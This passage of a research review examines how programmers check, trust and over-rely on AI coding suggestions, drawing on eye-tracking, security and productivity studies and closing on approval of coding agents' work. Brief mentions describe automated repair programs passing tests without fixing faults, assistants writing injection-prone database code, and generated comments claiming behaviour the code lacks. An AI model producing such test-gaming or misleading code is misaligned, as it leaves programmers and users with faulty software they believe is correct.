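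A programmer can also pay attention differently without spending more time. Before assistants based on language models were in common use, Bertram and colleagues had ten students review six patches (small proposed changes) to a Java charting library. Three patches, chosen at random, were labelled as the work of an automated repair program and the rest as the work of a human developer. The label made almost no difference to review time, which averaged 348 seconds for machine-labelled patches and 350 for human-labelled ones. It also did not significantly change the number of fixations, the length of saccades or the acceptance rate (60% for machine-labelled patches and 52% for human-labelled ones).

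But students appeared to spend more time on the surrounding code when they thought a human had written the patch, and more time on the tests when they thought a machine had. This would be sensible, because automated repair programs often produce patches that pass the available tests without properly fixing the fault.

The statistics behind this shift are doubtful. The paper reports F(1, 5) = 2.149 with p < 0.05 for the main test, but that F value with those degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.2. This may be a misprint, and a separate comparison of time spent on the relevant code was statistically significant. Still, the study had only ten participants, so the result is plausible but tentative.

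### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Time spent looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Madi | 15 students | Writing a game | Copilot or a human partner | 12% to 16% less per token with Copilot |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Reviewing code | AI label or no label | Up to 60% more with the label |
| Tang and colleagues | 28, mostly students | Repairing faulty code | Told or not told of AI origin | 23% more when told |
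| Bertram and colleagues | 10 students | Reviewing patches | Machine or human label | No change overall |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is the difference in tasks. In the last three studies, participants only had to judge or repair existing code. Al Madi's students were building a game under a time limit, so rereading suggestions left them less time to get it working.

Knowing that the code came from an AI can't be the whole explanation, because Al Madi's students knew when they were using Copilot and still looked at the code less. Khojah's participants also had instructions to review, a highlighted passage, a prompt to compare it with, and a briefing about a fictional company that required its developers to label AI code. Any of these could have encouraged them to slow down.

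All the participants knew that a device was tracking their eyes, so being watched doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, but it may have affected the studies differently. Someone reviewing code can easily guess that the researchers care about how well they read, while someone building a game might think mainly about the game. If being watched makes people more careful, programmers in ordinary work look at suggestions less than any of these figures indicate.

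Assistants have improved since 2022, which could matter too, but these studies provide little evidence about the effect. Al Madi and Tang used early versions of Copilot, and Khojah's reviewers saw no AI code, only a label that evoked their existing expectations of AI. Better assistants give programmers fewer reasons to check, but programmers have also had more time to learn how assistants fail. Finding out which effect is stronger would require tracking programmers' eyes while they write code with a current assistant, preferably over weeks of their own work.

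### Pressing Tab without a warning

Ordinary inline completion is much closer to the conditions in Al Madi's study than to those in the others. The grey text shows where the suggestion came from, but the programmer isn't asked to review it and is in the middle of writing something else. The extra attention that Khojah and Tang measured may therefore not apply to suggestions accepted with Tab. Adding a label might not help much either, since labels made no meaningful difference for very short passages, and inline suggestions are often only a line or two long.

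Once accepted, a suggestion looks like the rest of the file, so later readers are in the position of Tang's uninformed participants. Most of those participants didn't suspect that an AI had written the code, and as a group they fixed fewer of its faults. A programmer who accepts a suggestion without checking it may be leaving that job to someone with less reason to be suspicious.

None of these studies reports how often programmers accept a suggestion without their eyes ever stopping on it, which would be the most useful figure for interpreting an acceptance log. An eye tracker combined with a keystroke log could measure this directly. The result would be a minimum for the share of suggestions accepted before any check, because some programmers look at a suggestion without considering whether it is right.

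The Clover study didn't use an eye tracker, but it comes closer to everyday use because Hutchison and colleagues didn't warn students that some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Students who pressed Tab to accept a larger share of all suggestions also accepted a larger share of the wrong ones (correlation 0.73). Some correlation is expected, since a student who accepted everything would accept every planted error. But a student who accepted many suggestions after reading them and judging them good would still reject most of the planted errors. The correlation suggests that few of the frequent accepters were this selective. Students' average waiting time before acting on a suggestion was a much weaker predictor of the share of planted errors they accepted (correlation -0.26).

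## Why programmers skip the check, and what makes them do it

A programmer who presses Tab without reading the code may be careless, or may have judged correctly that reading it wasn't worth the time. A warning might help a careless programmer, but someone who skips checks to save time needs quicker checks or a stronger reason to make them.

### When a check pays

On average, a check saves more time than it takes if:

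(chance the suggestion is wrong) × (chance the check finds the fault) × (loss avoided by finding it) > (cost of the check)

Suppose that one suggestion in ten is wrong, that 15 seconds of reading reveals 70% of faults, and that finding a fault now saves ten minutes of debugging later. The check then saves 0.10 × 0.7 × 600 = 42 seconds on average, so it is worth making. These numbers are invented, but modest changes to them reverse the answer:

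| Situation | Average saving | Cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.10 × 0.7 × 600 = 42 s | 15 s | Yes |
| Only one suggestion in 50 is wrong | 0.02 × 0.7 × 600 = 8.4 s | 15 s | No |
| Only a fifth of the loss falls on the programmer | 0.10 × 0.7 × 120 = 8.4 s | 15 s | Not for the programmer |
| The programmer finds only a fifth of faults | 0.10 × 0.2 × 600 = 12 s | 15 s | No |
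| One in 50 is wrong, and a one-second glance finds a fifth of faults | 0.02 × 0.2 × 600 = 2.4 s | 1 s | Yes |

If the other numbers stay as in the starting case, the break-even error rate is 15 / (0.7 × 600), or about 3.6%. Below that rate, reading every suggestion takes more time than it saves, even though some are still wrong. The last row shows that the sensible alternative to a full reading may be a glance rather than no check. This fits the quick pattern matching that Barke and colleagues saw in programmers who already knew what they wanted to write.

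In the third row, the programmer's interests conflict with everyone else's. A programmer who skips the check saves 15 seconds and loses 8.4 on average, a net gain of 6.6. But the reviewers, colleagues and users who deal with the remaining faults lose 33.6 seconds, so the group as a whole is 27 seconds worse off. The programmer also has no reason to consider a company that trains a model on the acceptance log, because a mistaken approval in the log does the programmer no harm.

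The formula leaves a lot out. Finding a fault now saves much less time if automated tests would catch it an hour later. Some losses, such as a leaked customer database, are so large and rare that an average in seconds is nearly meaningless. Programmers also have to guess how often the assistant is wrong and how many faults they would notice.

### A bias or a sensible economy

If skipping checks is a reasonable way to save effort, people should check more when mistakes have worse consequences for them and when checking gets easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 participants in total. They looked for the exit of a maze while a simulated AI suggested an answer and, for some of them, explained it.

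On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced overreliance, and they helped more when they were easier to understand. In a separate study of 114 people, overreliance fell as the payment for correct answers rose. The researchers conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking.

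These results suggest that the stakes affect whether people accept automated advice. But people can respond to incentives and still check too little. For example, someone who should check 80% of suggestions might go from checking 20% to 40% when the pay doubles, which is still far short. Unlike a maze, code can also have faults that appear only with inputs nobody has tried.

Students in Skitka's flight experiment followed wrong instructions even though they doubted the aid and could easily check it. That seems like better evidence of bias, but a mistake in a simulation may have mattered so little to them that even an easy and perfect check wasn't worth much. To distinguish bias from a sensible choice to save effort, an experimenter has to vary the stakes, as the maze study did.

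Even a programmer who carefully weighs whether checking is worth the time can check too little, because skipping checks hides the evidence that they are needed. Suppose a programmer accepts 100 suggestions, ten of them wrong, and checks 30. Those 30 contain about three faults, and the programmer finds two. Someone who remembers this as "two faults in 100 suggestions" will put the error rate at 2%, below the break-even rate of 3.6%, and conclude that checking is a waste of time. The other faults turn up later, if at all, when the programmer may have forgotten which lines came from the assistant. Checking less therefore makes the assistant seem more reliable, which may be one reason why scrutiny declines over months of use.

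Skipping checks is therefore at least partly a choice, but programmers may base it on a poor estimate of how often the assistant is wrong. According to ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'*, 96% of developers surveyed by the code review company Sonar did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Choosing when to check helps explain this apparent contradiction, because a developer who expects one suggestion in 50 to be wrong doesn't fully trust the assistant but may still have good reason not to read everything it produces.

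Other answers in the survey also fit the cost-benefit account. Among respondents, 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing colleagues' code, and 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. In terms of the formula, the check takes more effort and finds less. The stakes also varied, since 88% used AI for prototypes, where skipping a check is much easier to defend, and 58% used it for business-critical internal software.

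These are self-reports, and Sonar has a commercial interest in showing that companies don't review enough code. The ITPro article doesn't give the number of respondents or the exact question, so "fewer than half" might leave out people who review most of their code but not all. The article also cites a survey by another company, Cloudsmith, in which 67% said they reviewed code before deploying it. Both figures could be accurate if some programmers review their code after committing it but before deploying it.

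### Trusting an assistant more than a colleague

Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, compared how people respond to an assistant and to a human partner. They randomly assigned 19 computer science students to work in pairs (six sessions) or alone with Copilot (seven sessions). Everyone had 45 minutes to write a password manager's missing functions, most of which read or changed a database. The students used an early version of Copilot that ran on Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021.

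The pairs talked to each other, and the students with Copilot thought aloud. The researchers divided this speech into episodes, each starting when someone needed or offered knowledge, and labelled each episode by how it ended. In "assimilation", the person understood the contribution, for example by saying "I get it" or restating it in their own words. In "trust", the person accepted it without fully understanding it, for example by saying "Fine with me". In the remaining episodes, people gave up, got sidetracked, or decided that they didn't need the information.

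Episodes were more than twice as likely to end in trust with Copilot as with a human partner, a statistically significant difference. Many students barely checked Copilot's suggestions and assumed the code would work. In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, the professor whose team ran the study, attributes this to "a certain degree of complacency".

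The paper itself also mentions time constraints, the lack of consequences for errors, and the effort of checking. Time pressure seems the weakest of these explanations, because the researchers had told participants that they didn't need to finish. Effort is more plausible. Students with a human partner could ask a quick question, and often did. Students with Copilot could only wait for suggestions or write a prompt as a code comment, so they had to work out unclear suggestions by themselves. Current assistants answer questions in a chat panel, which may have narrowed this gap.

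The extra trust may not have replaced understanding, because the share of episodes that ended in assimilation did not differ significantly between the pairs and the students working with Copilot. An eighth of the pairs' episodes ended because they got sidetracked, which almost never happened with Copilot. Students also learned from suggestions they hadn't asked for. Most forgot to add the command that saves changes to the database, and after Copilot suggested it in one function, they realised that other functions needed it too.

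The labels depend on what people said, and a student working alone has less reason to say out loud that they have understood something. One researcher did all the labelling, although four others checked a random sample. With only 13 sessions, a few unusually trusting students could account for much of the difference. The study didn't measure how often students accepted wrong code, so it is evidence of less scrutiny but not of overreliance.

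### What counts as a biased action

Zhou and colleagues give a much larger estimate of how common bias is, classing 48.8% of the 2,013 actions they observed as biased. This figure depends on how they coded an action.

The developers worked on their own projects for an hour while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the recordings into actions, each a distinct step toward a single goal, such as removing the padding from a text field. For each action, they noted what the developer did and said, any code a language model had generated, and whether the developer later undid the step. Two researchers then decided through discussion which of 15 categories of bias applied, if any. They had developed these categories with a cognitive psychologist, starting from a list of 239 biases. An action counted as biased if it matched at least one category.

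By this standard, 56.4% of the 808 actions that involved a language model were biased (456), compared with 43.7% of the other 1,205 (527). The abstract incorrectly gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a model; the correct figure is 46.4%.

Assistants don't appear to have made biased actions much more common overall. Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020) studied developers who worked without language models and, using ten categories of bias, classed 45.7% of 2,084 actions as biased. Zhou and colleagues applied the same categories to their own data and got 47.1%.

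Two of the 15 categories are most relevant to unexamined acceptances. "Instant gratification", which includes accepting code without reflection because it runs, applied to 19.3% of the actions that involved a model. "Suggester preference", which includes automation bias, applied to 12.6%. One participant building a web dashboard "did not want to deal with HTML", so he asked ChatGPT for a solution entirely in Python and pasted it in without review. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until he had a version that ran without errors, seven minutes later.

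The researchers coded this as bias, but skipping the review could also have been a reasonable way to save time. Learning enough HTML to review the code might have taken much longer than seven minutes. But the dashboard could run without errors and still display the wrong numbers.

Developers undid 29.8% of the biased actions that involved a model and 29.5% of all actions that involved a model, so knowing that an action was labeled biased barely helped predict whether it would need undoing. The main exception was "fixation", or sticking to an initial assumption despite new evidence, at 43.4%. Undone actions are a seriously limited measure of bad decisions, because a developer who accepts faulty code may not discover the fault within an hour, and Zhou and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on harm.

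The 48.8% is therefore the share of actions that resembled known biases, not an estimate of how often developers made wrong decisions or accepted code without checking it. Some of these actions were harmless, such as thanking the assistant, which was classed as "humanization".

### Programmers without a solution in mind

Beginners often have no solution in mind to compare a suggestion with, and experienced programmers may not have one either if they ask the assistant before thinking about the problem.

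Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, observed 20 students, nearly all graduate students, with 3 to 12 years of programming experience. Each completed two tasks with Copilot's chat panel, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and two without outside help. With the assistant, they spent significantly less time generating ideas and had fewer creative moments, which the researchers identified from recordings and from a pop-up that asked about "aha" moments every five minutes. Their code worked better, but their solutions to algorithmic problems were more alike.

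This difference in idea generation partly follows from the study's design, because students who couldn't use an assistant or the web had to come up with their own ideas. Among students who used Copilot, those who came up with ideas themselves and used it to implement or verify them had more creative moments than those who relied on it for ideas.

The study didn't measure how well students checked suggestions, but it suggests a plausible reason for skipping the check. A programmer without a plan finds fewer faults in a quick look and takes longer to do a careful one, and both make skipping more attractive.

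This problem is worse for beginners, which may be why the weaker students in Prather's study struggled with unhelpful suggestions. A beginner who notices only a fifth of faults may be right, according to the formula, to skip a 15-second check. But the formula includes only the time saved on the current task. Checking a suggestion also teaches a student to recognise faults, which makes later checks more effective, so a check that takes more time than it saves today could still be worthwhile over a whole course.

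### Making the check cheaper

If effort is a main reason programmers skip checks, making checks easier should help. Two experiments tested this with code. In both, people did better with the new tool, but neither experiment found a statistically significant improvement in correctness.

The first tool highlights the parts of a suggestion that are most likely to be wrong. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 employees of a large technology company three small Python tasks, each with a faulty suggestion from Codex to repair. Participants had ten minutes per task and worked under three conditions:

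- In one, they saw no highlights.
- In another, the tool highlighted tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability. This is easy to compute, but a low probability doesn't have to mean a fault. A new variable could have many good names, for example, so the probability of any one of them is low.
- In the third, the tool highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find these, the researchers had asked six other programmers to repair each suggestion, and they highlighted every token that at least four had changed.

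| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Automated tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | n/a | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Same tokens left unchanged without highlights | n/a | 76.8% | 53.5% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit. When likely edits were highlighted instead, participants changed more of the highlighted tokens, and they finished faster than with low-probability highlights (p = 0.003). The evidence that they finished faster than with no highlights was weaker (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could easily be due to chance (p = 0.145). The time limit also makes those differences harder to interpret, because 70% of participants ran out of time with no highlights or low-probability highlights, compared with 44% with likely-edit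 highlights.

This was close to a best case, because the highlights came from people who had already repaired the same code. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code, perhaps by learning from logs of earlier edits. If programmers had accepted many of the suggestions in those logs without examining them, the tool would tend not to highlight the faults that people usually overlook.

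Highlights could also discourage people from checking the rest of the code. In a task on converting numbers to base 7, participants could pass all the tests by deleting one highlighted zero, but the code still failed in a rare case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight submitted code with this fault, about the same proportion as in the other conditions, but they submitted it sooner. The researchers call this inconclusive because the numbers are so small. If the effect is real, it resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's experiment.

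The second tool makes it easier to check code by running it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an editor that shows the values of variables next to each line and updates them whenever the code changes. Of their 17 participants, most of them students, eight used the live display. The other nine had to click a Run button and add print statements to see intermediate values.

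In one task, participants had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically. They could choose from five suggestions, none of which handled ties correctly. Three of the nine people without the live display submitted a wrong solution, believing it was right. One of them had never run the code, and the other two had tested only one suggestion, on the input supplied. One of those two had also relied on a comment in the code about breaking ties alphabetically, which the code didn't do.

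Nobody with the live display made this mistake, and five of the eight noticed the ties by looking at intermediate values. In a second task, calculating statistics from a table, three people without the display ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right, compared with none of those with it. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.206 in both tasks), and one person accounts for two of the six failures.

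The evidence is stronger that the display changed how people checked. In the second task, people with the display spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel that listed the suggestions, compared with 30% for those without it (p = 0.02), and they reported less mental effort. They appear to have read less because they had an easier way to check. Less reading time is therefore not always a sign of carelessness, which also matters for interpreting the eye-tracking results.

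A live display needs a complete program and suitable example inputs, so it works better for a short function than for an agent's changes to a dozen files. It also shows only what happens with the inputs someone has chosen.

Another way to reduce the effort of checking is to group suggestions that make sense only together. In Mozannar's logistic regression example, an assistant that proposed the method and the call to it together would let programmers check both before accepting either. The argument for grouping comes from that example rather than from an experiment. Grouping also makes suggestions longer, and programmers who know what they want tend to reject long suggestions. Those who accept one approve more code with a single key press.

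### Making people stop and think

Some designs make the check harder to skip by adding a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a required pause before a diagnosis.

The clearest evidence of fewer wrong acceptances comes from this approach, but not from programming. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI recommended replacements and was sometimes wrong. The researchers tested three forcing functions:

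- Participants saw the recommendation only if they clicked a button.
- Participants made their own choice first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds before the recommendation appeared.

Taken together, these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong recommendations when they would have chosen better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the designs may do least for the people most inclined to skip a check.

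The forcing functions also made people less likely to follow correct recommendations, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out in their maze paper. Some of the reduction in overreliance may therefore have come from a general reluctance to accept advice rather than from better judgement. In programming, such reluctance would mean rejecting more good code along with the bad.

A compulsory wait gives programmers less reason to skip the check, because someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway can make a 15-second check without losing any time. But applying the same delay to every inline suggestion would be impractical. Participants in Mozannar's study accepted about 17 suggestions in an average session of 12 minutes, so a 30-second wait before each acceptance would have added more than eight minutes.

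*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues against slowing down every decision equally and suggests concentrating on cases such as large generated changes. It also warns that forcing functions can improve the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to get past them by typing meaningless text. If a team adds a compulsory step but keeps a deadline that was already impossible to meet, reviewers may have even less time for the changes that could do the most damage.

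## Confidence that outruns correctness

Even a programmer who checks every suggestion can be wrong about whether the code is correct, how thorough the check was, or whether the assistant saved time. These mistakes can occur separately. For example, a programmer might be right that they read an encryption function line by line and finished sooner than usual, but wrong that the code is correct, because they missed a flaw that only a specialist would recognise.

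### Believing that insecure code is secure

Insecure code usually runs normally until somebody attacks it, so security tasks are a good way to test whether programmers' beliefs about their code are correct. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them university students, up to two hours to write several short pieces of code. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and 14 to work without one. Those with the assistant typed requests into a separate panel and copied the answers they wanted into their code. Both groups could search the web and knew that the tasks concerned security.

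The researchers discarded one task because its wording was too vague. For the other five, these are the shares of answers that they judged fully secure:

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Adding a digital signature to a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Opening files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
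| Adding a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turning a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

Across the five tasks, that comes to 31 of 165 answers (19%) with the assistant and 22 of 70 (31%) without it.

A typical flaw in the database task was inserting the student's name directly into the text of the database command, which the assistant often did. This works for ordinary names, but an attacker can enter database code as a name and make the program run it. Of the answers from the group with the assistant, 36% had this flaw, compared with 7% of the others.

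The evidence for a real difference is weaker than the abstract suggests. Perry and colleagues write there that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", but once they adjusted for programming experience, student status and security training, the difference across all tasks fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The gap in the signature task also comes more from unfinished work than from bad security. With the assistant, 36% of those answers didn't run or used code whose security the researchers couldn't determine, compared with 14% without it. The researchers classed no signature answers in either group as plainly insecure.

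Participants also rated how secure they thought each answer was. The group with the assistant gave higher average ratings on all five tasks, including the four on which it did worse. Among people who gave insecure answers to the encryption task, those with the assistant rated the security of those answers at 3.5 on average, and those without it at 2.0. Only two people without the assistant gave an insecure answer to that task, so this comparison is fragile, and the consistent difference across all five tasks is better evidence.

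People with the assistant may have been more confident because they looked fewer things up. Some of the code libraries it used have a warning in their documentation against using them where security matters. Programmers who copy a finished answer may miss that warning, which they would probably have seen if they had searched for the library themselves.

Successful tests can also create false confidence. One participant received a signing function that lacked the line for loading its library. The participant worked out the problem from the error message, added the line, wrote tests and submitted the code once it passed. This participant had checked the suggestion more carefully than many programmers do and had an honest reason to be confident, but the tests covered only whether the function worked, not whether it was secure.

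### Similar code with and without suggestions

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect on security. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C, a language where memory-handling mistakes often create security holes. Half the students received short inline suggestions from a Codex model. Three of the researchers then read all the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from, and counted the weaknesses.

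Students with suggestions had slightly fewer severe weaknesses per line of code than the other group, but slightly more per function (2.21 compared with 2.09). For functions that compiled, a statistical test indicated that their rate per line was at most 10% higher than the other group's (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the supplied tests, the same test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

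The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since the C task was also the one on which Perry's participants did no worse with the assistant. In Perry's Python and JavaScript tasks, security often depended on choosing a suitable library or knowing a standard precaution, and people who copied an answer left that to the assistant. In the shopping list program, security depended on handling memory correctly throughout, and students' own code was about as faulty as the suggested code, which made up about a third of what the assisted students submitted and contained about a third of their bugs. Sandoval's students also had far more time and saw a few lines at a time instead of a complete answer. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

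Sandoval and colleagues found that functions that passed the supplied tests still had more than two severe weaknesses each on average, both with suggestions (2.24) and without them (2.14). Passing the tests could therefore mislead students in either group, because it gave them an obvious reason to think their code was finished. The study doesn't show whether suggestions made students more confident, since the researchers used the exit questionnaire to collect demographic information.

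Today's models are much better than the ones in these studies, so the rates of insecure code are out of date. But programmers still can't see most security flaws by running the code.

### Judging one's own checking

People can also be wrong about how carefully they checked. In Khojah's eye-tracking study, reviewers' accounts of how they had read the code often didn't match the recordings of their gaze.

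O'Brien and colleagues surveyed researchers rather than observing them, and asked them to rate their confidence in evaluating the assistant's output from 1 to 5. These ratings had no reliable connection with the checks respondents reported, so knowing that someone had compared the output with a published result, rather than just running the code, would not have helped much in predicting that person's confidence. The ratings were more closely related to respondents' confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task alone.

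Part of this has a harmless explanation, since for some tasks a glance at the result is enough to justify confidence. But if people based their confidence mainly on the strength of their checks, those who made stronger checks should usually have been more confident. Respondents may instead have been rating the tool's ability or their own. Less experienced programmers rated the tool above themselves, and more experienced ones did the opposite.

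Confidence in the tool also seems to go with less checking. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly, fewer than a fifth of whom worked in computing or mathematics. Respondents described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically about 59% of them. They generally took critical thinking to mean steps to ensure quality, such as refining the prompt, testing the code or comparing the answer with an outside source.

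For each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant reported critical thinking fell by half. One more point would lower a 59% chance to about 42%. Self-confidence had the opposite association. The odds rose by about 30% for each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone, and by about 36% for each point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output.

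Participants also said that evaluating their work took less effort with AI than without it in 55% of the tasks for which they answered that question. The reduction tended to be greater when they were more confident in the AI. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that lower effort could mean that the AI helped people think critically or that people did less critical thinking.

These associations don't establish that confidence in AI causes people to check less. Someone who checks and finds mistakes will become less confident, so the cause could run the other way. Confidence may also be justified, in which case checking less could be a sensible way to save time. The survey's reliance on self-reports is a more serious problem here, because a participant who checked poorly but thought they had checked well would have counted as a critical thinker.

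### Feeling faster while working more slowly

People's impressions of whether an assistant helps them are also unreliable. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

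The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, although they could also work without AI.

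| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect is wide, from 2% to 39% more time, but even its lower end is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

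The developers had a fairly good idea of which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which is harder to learn from experience because a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

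Although the developers overestimated how much AI helped, they were critical of its code. Those who used Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and every developer reported having to modify AI-generated code. Their projects had strict review standards, and the changes they merged rarely contained mistakes. Developers can therefore judge suggestions carefully and still be wrong about whether the assistant saves them time. Some of this checking may have contributed to the slowdown, because developers often spent time reviewing, testing or editing code before they rejected it.

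The trial also allows a rough comparison between how much developers said they checked and how much checking was observed. In a survey, 75% of the developers said that they read every line of AI-generated code. In screen recordings of 44 tasks with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. The claim could still be true, because eleven minutes is enough to read a short change closely, and some reading probably happened during testing. To test the claim, the researchers would have had to compare the time spent on each suggestion with its length.

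These results don't apply to all programmers. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and AI appeared to slow them down more on familiar kinds of task. Becker and colleagues expect that AI could save a lot of time for people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The developers also knew when they were using AI, and reported their own working times.

### Why the effect is harder to measure now

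METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

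METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably added to the problem. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take 20 hours by hand.

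Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 10% on six and by 70% on the other four. The average saving is 34%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

For this reason, METR thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. This assumes that AI really would have saved more time on the tasks developers held back. Developers' expectations in the first trial were badly wrong on average, but they could still have been right about which tasks AI would help with most. The developer quoted above, for instance, expected a tenfold difference, which is too large to be a slight misjudgement.

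Agents also make working time harder to define. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now use agents to work on several tasks at once. If a developer starts an agent on one task and fixes an unrelated bug while waiting, it isn't clear how many minutes to count towards each.

Developers who say in 2026 that AI saves them time may therefore be right. But developers in the first trial believed this even though AI was slowing them down, and the second trial can't establish how accurate their beliefs have become.

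### Why asking for a rating would not repair the label

A company that suspects its acceptance log is full of careless approvals could ask programmers to rate the code, which would clear up some of the ambiguity about why they accepted it. A programmer who accepted a faulty suggestion because it was easier to fix than to type could say so, and one who hadn't read it could admit that or go back and read it. But a programmer who wrongly believes the code is correct will, in good faith, give it a good rating for the same reason they accepted it.

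Suppose programmers accept 100 suggestions, 20 of them faulty, and notice eight of the faulty ones. The log records 100 approvals, 20% of them wrong. If the programmers had approved only the suggestions they believed were correct, the log would record 92 approvals, 12 of them (13%) wrong. But those 12 are the errors programmers overlook, so training on these ratings would still reward code for looking right.

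Ratings of the assistant could be even more misleading, because the people it misled may rate it highest. In Perry's study, participants who gave insecure answers tended to trust the assistant more to write secure code. On the task of restricting access to a folder, the average trust rating was 4.0 among those with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure ones. Only four people with the assistant gave a secure answer to that task, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

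Asking developers whether the assistant was helpful has a similar problem. Most of METR's developers would presumably have said in 2025 that it saved them time. Sandoval and colleagues cite a GitHub survey of 2,047 Copilot users in which the number of suggestions a person accepted best predicted how productive they felt. Acceptances and helpfulness ratings may both reflect the same impression, so their agreement is weak evidence that the impression is accurate.

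Who gives the rating may matter more than how the company asks for it. Perry and colleagues suggest collecting feedback specifically about security to train assistants, but many of their participants would have been poor judges of it. In their analysis of all five tasks, having taken a security course made about as much difference to the security of the answers as working without the assistant. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, while those without it copied 25%.

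## Approving the work of coding agents

In the 2022 Copilot sessions, the suggestions that programmers verified averaged 69 characters. An agent can write hundreds of lines before anyone has to review them. According to Microsoft's *Copilot agent mode*, one click on Keep in Visual Studio can accept every edit made since the last time Keep was clicked.

The default is also different: if the programmer does nothing, an agent's edits stay, whereas grey text disappears. GitHub (2025) adopted the labels "Keep" and "Undo" to reflect this.

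In shared projects, an agent's work usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes, which reviewers can approve, comment on or send back. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where a fairly typical agent-built pull request changed 922 lines. Approving it takes one click, but reading it once at three seconds a line would take 46 minutes.

Midway through a task, an agent may also ask the programmer for permission to run a command, read a file or connect to the internet. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, treat this approval as a separate check from code review, because an action can do harm that never appears in the code. For example, a command might delete a database without changing any source file. The programmer also has to predict what the action will do, whereas a reviewer can reread finished code as often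 as necessary.

### Acceptances without a human decision

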